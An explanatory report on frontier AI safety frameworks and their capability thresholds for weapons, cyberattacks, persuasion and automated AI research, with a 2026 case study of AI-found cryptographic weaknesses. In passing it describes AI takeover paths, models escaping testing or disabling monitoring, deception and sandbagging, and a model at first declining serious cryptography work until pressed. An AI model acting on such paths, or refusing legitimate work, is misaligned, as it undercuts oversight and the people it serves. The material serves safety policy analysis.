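# Which AI capabilities matter most for catastrophic risk, and why shifting definitions weaken safety thresholds

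## What is a capability threshold, and what is it supposed to do?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government names in advance, and that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt once a system reaches it. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models publish their thresholds in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety non-profit METR, compares twelve of these policies and finds that three dangers come up most often: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that automates or strengthens cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Each threshold rests on a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could lead to catastrophe, including who acts, what steps they take and what happens as a result.

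Capability thresholds are a response to uncertainty about when, or whether, a given dangerous ability will appear. Safeguards strict enough for a dangerous model are costly and add little benefit when the model is harmless. But abilities can appear quickly, and a developer that starts building safeguards only after a dangerous ability appears may be too late.

### The if-then commitment

Companies settled on a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it this way in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

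In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y consists of two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in ways that stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

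Capability thresholds are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same conditional promise, since the second group thinks it will require little more than some testing. The promise also gives test designers something definite to look for and security teams a deadline.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had wider hopes for its thresholds, which it described in the post announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It hoped they would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and lead competitors to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and that governments would then help with safeguards no single company could manage. By Anthropic's own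 assessment, the first two hopes largely came true, but it mostly failed to persuade governments and other companies. It built filters that block weapons-related content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within months. Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it, which weakened its case to outsiders.

### From one company's policy to law

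METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) put the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which rise with a model's abilities, are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It also acknowledged that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built.

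At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. Ministers from 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

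Lawmakers then built on the voluntary frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it lets them choose the thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework.

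While the law was making frameworks compulsory, Anthropic loosened its own framework's commitments about what to do once a threshold is reached. Since February 2026 it has kept two lists of safeguards for each threshold, one of what it plans to do regardless of competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic declines to commit unconditionally to the industry-wide list. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

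### The five parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has a task, an actor who uses the system to attempt it, a baseline for comparison, a level that counts as crossing, and someone who decides from evidence whether the system has reached that level. One of the fullest public examples is CBRN-3, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the threshold concerns help for people with only basic technical training.

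The task is to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic joined these verbs with "or" in the detailed appendix but wrote "create/obtain and deploy" in the summary table of the same document. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but not deploy it would cross the threshold as worded in the appendix, but arguably not as worded in the table.

The actor is an individual or group with a basic science or engineering background, such as an undergraduate degree. Anthropic assumed that these people have funding, up to a year to spend and full access to the model, but no specialised expertise at the start. Many thresholds are much vaguer about the actor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets, which leaves open whether the user is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only with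 novices may underestimate how much the model helps a skilled team.

Anthropic chose the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline. The baseline determines how much of the danger counts as the model's own contribution (its marginal risk), and a baseline fixed at 2023 does not rise as AI improves. Anthropic said in a footnote that it wanted to measure risk relative to the world in 2023, but admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It had similarly excluded other companies' language models from the baseline in its original policy, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

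The level is the least precisely defined part. A model crosses CBRN-3 if it can "significantly assist" the actor, but Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a confidential list of particular capabilities instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 novices would succeed with 2023 resources and 6 in 100 would succeed with the model. The model would triple the number of successful attackers, but 94 in 100 would still fail. Honest assessors could disagree about whether that assistance is significant or marginal. Amazon's threshold for these weapons has the same problem. It requires "material uplift", which the company proposes to measure in controlled studies, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Amazon never defined how much uplift is material.

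At Anthropic in 2025, staff compiled test results and arguments into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, made the final decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that May. Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out a crossing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders can seldom check such decisions because companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes.

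Other companies fill in the same parts differently. The table compares the CBRN-3 wording from the appendix to Anthropic's policy with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings that METR collected. All three date from 2025 and cover roughly the same risk.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN "reference scenarios" |
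| Actor | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Level | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Added expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's threshold describes harm in the world, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's describe help given to a person. Anterola and colleagues found a similar split in the companies' cyber thresholds, and noted that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's.

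### The threshold and the test

No company can test a threshold like CBRN-3 directly. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it in the Carnegie Endowment primer, would give determined non-experts money, equipment and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Developers instead use proxy tests, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the threshold.

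Proxies vary in how closely they resemble a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, sorts common assessments into three kinds. The easiest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one step that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, novices work through a safe version of a long part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the difference in how well the two groups do.

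Most everyday tests are of the simpler sort, which can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm it. A biology quiz is strictly easier than coaching a novice through a weapons project, so a model that fails the quiz almost certainly lacks the more dangerous ability, but passing shows only that the model knows some biology. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that it was high. Some developers therefore leave a buffer, starting safeguards when a proxy suggests that the threshold is near.

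### Ability, willingness and elicitation

Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, even if it normally refuses to do it. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still know a great deal about them. Developers train models to refuse, but users can often get around this with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. Anyone who steals a model's weights or finds a good jailbreak can use whatever abilities the model has. A tester who mistakes refusal for ignorance will therefore record a dangerous model as safe. For this reason, Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to testing versions of its models without the safety training that could hide dangerous capabilities.

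Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It includes careful prompting, extra training on the relevant kind of task (fine-tuning), access to tools, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and work through many steps. These methods can greatly affect the result, and so can the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a problem on 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability, when its training data included very similar questions and it would do worse on new ones.

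Every test therefore involves an implicit choice about how hard to try to elicit a capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy quantified that effort by counting a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the dangerous capabilities with further training and other techniques costing less than 1 per cent of its original training cost. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. It also disclosed then that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, the repeated sampling in the example above. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low.

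### Movement in the parts

Some changes to a threshold are visible in its text, but a reader who remembers only a phrase such as "significantly help" can miss them. The entry for non-novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's July 2026 policy still refers to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. But it no longer covers nuclear or radiological weapons, and it now requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It also doesn't specify a 2023 baseline, a year of work or any funding.

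Other changes don't alter the policy's text. If a company compares its model with "existing tools", the baseline rises each time somebody releases a better tool. Executives can interpret "significant" more strictly than their predecessors did. Testers can swap one proxy for another, or put less effort into elicitation. Anthropic has openly reworded its threshold for automated AI research several times since 2024, and there have also been disputes over how to interpret it. The central question about capability thresholds is how much protection a safety promise still provides when any part of its trigger can change while the policy appears unchanged.

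## How can one tell which capabilities matter most?

A threshold gives no protection if it covers the wrong capability, and developers cannot test for everything a model might do. They mostly choose which capabilities to test by working backwards from a catastrophe. They list the steps that lead to it, find the step where people or machines now fail, and ask whether AI would remove that obstacle.

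Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a version of this procedure. The company looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually work out such scenarios with specialists in the relevant field, using historical cases and forecasts of model capabilities.

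### Finding the bottleneck

The step most likely to fail deserves the most attention. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a plot has five steps and the plotters' chances of completing them are 90, 80, 5, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 1.5 per cent. An AI system that made the first step certain would raise the overall chance only to about 1.7 per cent. A system that raised the third step from 5 to 50 per cent would raise it tenfold, to about 15 per cent.

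If a step succeeds with probability p, perfecting it can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p. Help with an easy step therefore adds little risk, however impressive it looks in a demonstration.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this reasoning. The catastrophe is an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The actor is a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team would have to take a new weapon from design to use.

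Such a team is assumed to have money and general scientific training. According to Anthropic, it still lacks scarce expertise and would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist, with the baseline being a world that has only the AI models of 2023. The scarcity protects the public because most specialists would presumably refuse, and those who agreed could help only a few teams. A stolen or jailbroken model with the same skill could help any number of teams.

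The bottleneck depends on the actor. Anthropic's other weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training who want a known weapon but lack competence that many professionals have. A model might supply that competence without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division. Its "High" level covers helping novices with known threats, and its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

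The expertise argument has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. However, one failed programme can't show which missing skill mattered most, and experts can misjudge the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, describes testers who treat thinking up a new weapon as the hard part. A model that fails their test could still help an attacker in a way they didn't examine. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass with later ones. Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely.

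The same reasoning can justify removing an ability from a list. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories, partly because advice from a model does not remove the physical barriers to building them, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. Its other reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That limits how well the company can measure the danger but does not affect how large the danger is.

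### Three earlier accounts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started with one catastrophe, an AI system taking control of the world, and reasoned backwards to the capabilities that could help cause it. The system would need what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a system gain one: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

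Each of Bostrom's six capabilities could help an AI system take over in a different way. A system confined to one computer might persuade its operators to release it, or hack its way out. It could also earn money and buy influence. Bostrom singled out intelligence amplification because a system could use it to acquire the other five.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, focused on systems that meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over people would allow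 them to do. A highly capable chemistry program that makes no plans falls outside his argument, though a terrorist might still misuse it.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes considered misuse and takeover together. To give developers a list to test against, they named nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used for real. Self-proliferation is the ability to escape a developer's control and keep copies of itself running elsewhere.

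### The companies' lists

The table compares these accounts with the current lists of three companies. OpenAI's list dates from April 2025 but is still in use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company rated a new model under it in November 2026. "Research" marks abilities that OpenAI studies but has not set High and Critical thresholds for.

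| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Intelligence amplification | Advanced capability | AI development | Automated R&D | AI self-improvement | Machine learning R&D |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Within technology research | Advanced capability | Weapons acquisition | Two thresholds | Biological and chemical | CBRN |
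| Cyberattack | Hacking | Advanced capability | Cyber-offence | None | Cybersecurity | Cyber |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Advanced capability | Persuasion and manipulation | None | Removed in 2025 | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) |
| Long-term planning | Strategising | Planning | Long-horizon planning, political strategy | Within misalignment threshold | Long-range autonomy (research) | None of its own |
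| Deception and awareness | None of its own | Strategic awareness | Deception, situational awareness | Within misalignment threshold | Sandbagging, undermining safeguards (research) | Stealth and situational awareness |
| Self-replication | None of its own | None of its own | Self-proliferation | None since 2024 | Autonomous replication (research) | None |
| Earning money | Economic productivity | Advanced capability | None of its own | None | None | None |

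Only AI research and weapons appear on every company's list. Economic productivity has disappeared from the lists, perhaps because developers are trying to sell it and a threshold for it would apply to every useful model. The abilities a system would need to plot against its developers have mostly moved into research categories or broader thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that self-replication, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and turned its threshold for that ability into a checkpoint that prompted further testing.

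### What earns an ability a place

OpenAI is unusually explicit about its criteria. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these criteria explain much of the table, along with a consideration that OpenAI uses but leaves out of its formal test.

The first criterion is how severe a harm the capability could cause, and companies define severity differently. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic reserves its policy for risks such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack costing $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's, which may help explain why Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed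 its main thresholds to the threats that need the strictest handling, and in April 2026 the company added a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm.

Speed and irreversibility affect how much anyone can do after the harm begins. OpenAI requires either that people feel the harm at once or that there be no feasible way to put it right. Google keeps slower dangers on its list but asks for less costly protection of the model's weights, on the grounds that society has time to adapt.

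OpenAI's list includes the bottleneck question under the name "net new". An outcome counts as net new only if nobody could have achieved it at that scale, with those resources or for that cost using older tools, such as those of 2021.

Some capabilities also matter because they make others possible or weaken the defences against them, although OpenAI's five criteria don't include this. Automated AI research is the clearest example. OpenAI describes another in its notes on cybersecurity. A model that could hack and act alone for long periods might escape its test environment or disable monitoring, and OpenAI could then be unable to track the other risks.

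Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on the testers. OpenAI has a reason to ask for it, since a threshold that nobody can test is of little use. But the rule can move a serious danger to a secondary list merely because the science is immature. Anthropic makes a similar compromise. Its research threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

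### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion is one capability whose importance depends on these criteria. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked it alongside weapons and hacking. The highest level was for a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI argued that the risks of persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of images and text. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will deal with persuasion through other measures, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split on the revision as a whole. Several praised its clearer risk categories,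 while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold describes a model that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and acknowledges that research on the subject is at an early stage. It accepts much of OpenAI's reasoning, since it expects the harm to develop more slowly and social defences to work against it. Google concludes that the safeguards can therefore be lighter, whereas OpenAI concluded that persuasion should be handled outside its framework.

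OpenAI has the better case on election propaganda, because the damage builds up over many messages, other people can answer them, and no single company controls the outcome. Its case is weaker for the danger Bostrom had in mind, a system that manipulates the few people responsible for restraining it. Such manipulation could take one conversation, and labelling standards would not help. OpenAI covers part of this danger in its research categories, which mention social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and deception, but those categories have no High or Critical level of their own.

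### One ability or several together?

Most thresholds describe one kind of task, but a catastrophe usually requires several abilities. Shevlane and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's capabilities, taken together, would be enough to cause extreme harm. They noted that a model does not need every ability, because people or other AI systems could supply what it lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum raises the same problem for bottleneck tests, which usually examine one model at a time. Suppose one model has good ideas but can't work out the details, and another has the opposite strengths. Each would fail a test of the complete task, but an attacker who used both might succeed.

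The argument for focusing on single abilities is that studying every combination is impractical. Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, too many for any developer to study each one fully. If the chosen ability is a true bottleneck, a model that lacks it cannot follow that path to catastrophe, whatever else it can do.

That defence works better for weapons than for an AI system acting against its developer, where no single ability is an obvious bottleneck. Companies have started to use combinations of abilities for that risk. Google pairs stealth with situational awareness in one threshold. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) if a model has long-range autonomy and a High or Critical level in any tracked category. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*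 objects that only the cyber category directly triggers safeguards of this kind, so their use depends heavily on where OpenAI draws the cyber threshold.

### Does capability matter less than power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more basic objection to capability lists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system gains power when people connect it to things that matter and let it act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. A business would want a system to prove reliable in minor roles before trusting it with major ones.

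They conclude that safety policy should focus on how people deploy AI and on defences outside the model. Their example is the phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into revealing a password. A request for a persuasive email often contains nothing to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and other defences near the victim are better placed to stop the attack. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, OpenAI lost little by dropping persuasion.

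Carlsmith's figures give the objection some support. He divided the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six conditions and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, whose product is about 5 per cent. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.) Only the first is about whether anyone can build the necessary AI systems. The others concern incentives to use them, the difficulty of aligning them, and what happens after deployment. Making the first condition certain would raise the product only from about 5 to 8 per cent.

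Weapons are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An attacker with a stolen model needs no employer or regulator to trust it, and a defence near the victim may come too late against a new disease. Danger can also arise before a company deploys a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI noted that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September.

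Some thresholds now also take power into account. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned systems applies only when people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be below this threshold in a research trial and above it once the company relies on it to operate. The objection is therefore strong for abilities that become dangerous only when institutions hand over control, such as strategy or management, but much weaker for abilities that one malicious user can exploit with one copy of a model.

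### A test case: the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. None of the three companies lists this ability by name, but it became a matter of national security that year. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time. AI systems had already found many errors in the programs that implement cryptography before they found weaknesses in the mathematics.

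The first public results came in July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Neither attack threatened systems in use, because nobody has deployed HAWK and the AES attack works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds.

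Anthropic (2026) disclosed more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that they and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately warning the US government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

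The broad categories already covered this fairly well. It fits under Bostrom's "hacking" and Shevlane and colleagues' "cyber-offence". It also fits under Google's cyber threshold, which specifies a result (additional harm on a severe scale from high-impact attacks) but no particular technique.

More specific wording fits mathematical weaknesses less well. OpenAI describes automated attacks on well-defended targets and the discovery of exploitable vulnerabilities. But a mathematical weakness can expose a program that contains no mistakes, and someone can decode intercepted messages without breaking into any computer. OpenAI's assessors could reasonably count such a weakness as a vulnerability, but they would have to interpret the text.

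Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The nearest entry on its list covers research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, and a model crosses that threshold only if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams. The HAWK attack took one researcher, working with Claude, a week.

Backward reasoning would probably have missed the route as well, because listing the steps on a known path does not reveal a path that nobody has thought of. A few years ago, most specialists would have said that internet encryption was safe because nobody had a large quantum computer, which could quickly solve some of the problems underlying it. The AI systems found a different route, through mathematics.

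One part of the method, looking for scarce expertise, did carry over to cryptography. Anthropic's biological threshold rests on the idea that a capable team can't cause a catastrophe without expertise that only a few hundred people have. Cryptography had a similar barrier, yet the person who guided the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science and was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. A developer that looked for scarce expertise in every field, not only biology, would have had a reason to list code-breaking. The bottleneck then moved to checking results, as the arithmetic of the five steps would suggest. Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to check the AES result.

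The world was also partly prepared, by luck, because governments had already approved replacement methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic reports that the new weaknesses do not affect the US standards. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, since the change was already under way. The remaining danger depends largely on how fast organisations switch, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline for switching from several years away to the first half of 2027, but switching cannot protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

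Open-ended testing found the ability, but would have missed it with weaker elicitation. According to Anthropic, language models had gone within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. But Claude at first declined to work seriously on AES, saying it was impossible to improve on such well-studied attacks. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new.

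The demand to slow down also came from outside the companies' frameworks. The National Security Agency feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, and VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

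## Why do many lists put automated AI research first?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The main reason to worry about it is that, although it harms nobody directly, it could bring forward every other ability on the companies' lists and leave less time to test for each. For example, AI's rapid advance in cryptography took about a year. It would have taken three months if AI had been improving four times as fast.

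Tom Davidson, who studies automated AI research at the non-profit Forethought, explains the argument in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Davidson says the top researchers behind today's biggest advances may number only in the "double digits". A company whose models could match those people could run thousands or millions of copies of the models, which would find better ways to build AI and produce models that were even better researchers. Interviews with AI researchers suggested that this might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, while Davidson has considered a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

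If automated research sped up AI development, companies would first run short of time for testing. As a made-up example, suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 12 months and needs three months to test each one. If development became four times as fast, the next model would be ready just as the company finished testing the last. AI could speed up some of the tests, but not a study in which human novices spend weeks in a laboratory.

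According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, similarly worries that risk assessment and governance in general are probably too immature to notice when a rapid burst of progress starts to go wrong. A company that did notice and held its model back might then have it stolen. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is quoted as expecting the AI systems produced by such a process to develop novel weapons very quickly.

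AI companies largely accept the premise, and some are trying to build the ability anyway. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They said that by March 2028, OpenAI might have AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own staff. One of their reasons is that they think people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. Such help could offset some of the danger, but only if companies direct enough of the new research effort towards safety.

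### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI software (algorithms, data and training methods) lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so progress may not keep accelerating. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, models both effects. It holds computing power fixed, so that AI can improve only through software.

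Suppose that each doubling of software quality doubles the speed at which AI systems can do research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the first, the AI systems, now working twice as fast, will finish it in 9 months. If difficulty keeps rising at that rate, the third takes just under 7 months and the fourth about 5. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the AI systems keep improving.

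Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Forethought expresses this condition in terms of the returns to research, often written r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the example, r is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

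The model depends on the returns to research, the initial speed-up when AI first takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of software. Software has limits because no algorithm can extract unlimited ability from a fixed set of chips. Without such limits, the accelerating example would produce infinitely many doublings within four years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from past rates of algorithmic improvement that returns could be high enough for the loop to accelerate. The later Forethought model draws heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting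 harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the example above, and the outcome depends on how much harder.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking this. But progress rises by less than researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power. Testing a new training method usually takes a large number of chips. A team with ten times as many ideas, but only enough chips to test the same number as before, gains mainly by choosing better ideas to test.

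A standard model of research progress gives each input an exponent. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.4 × compute^0.6. If compute stays the same and labour becomes four times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7. If labour becomes twelve times as productive, the factor is about 2.7. Doubling the pace would take about 5.7 times the labour.

The fourfold and twelvefold cases match what Anthropic's staff have reported about themselves. A survey in March 2026 gave a median of fourfold. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at around twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR measured progress at only about 1.9 times its earlier pace. The October answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR regarded them as very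 weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, recalls a METR trial in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most careful public attempt to interpret the March figure. It points out that "four times as productive" could mean several things. It might mean that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, though some of that work may be tasks nobody would have bothered to do by hand. It might also mean that AI is worth as much as quadrupling the number of staff, or as much as having the existing staff do everything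 four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which would be a much larger gain.

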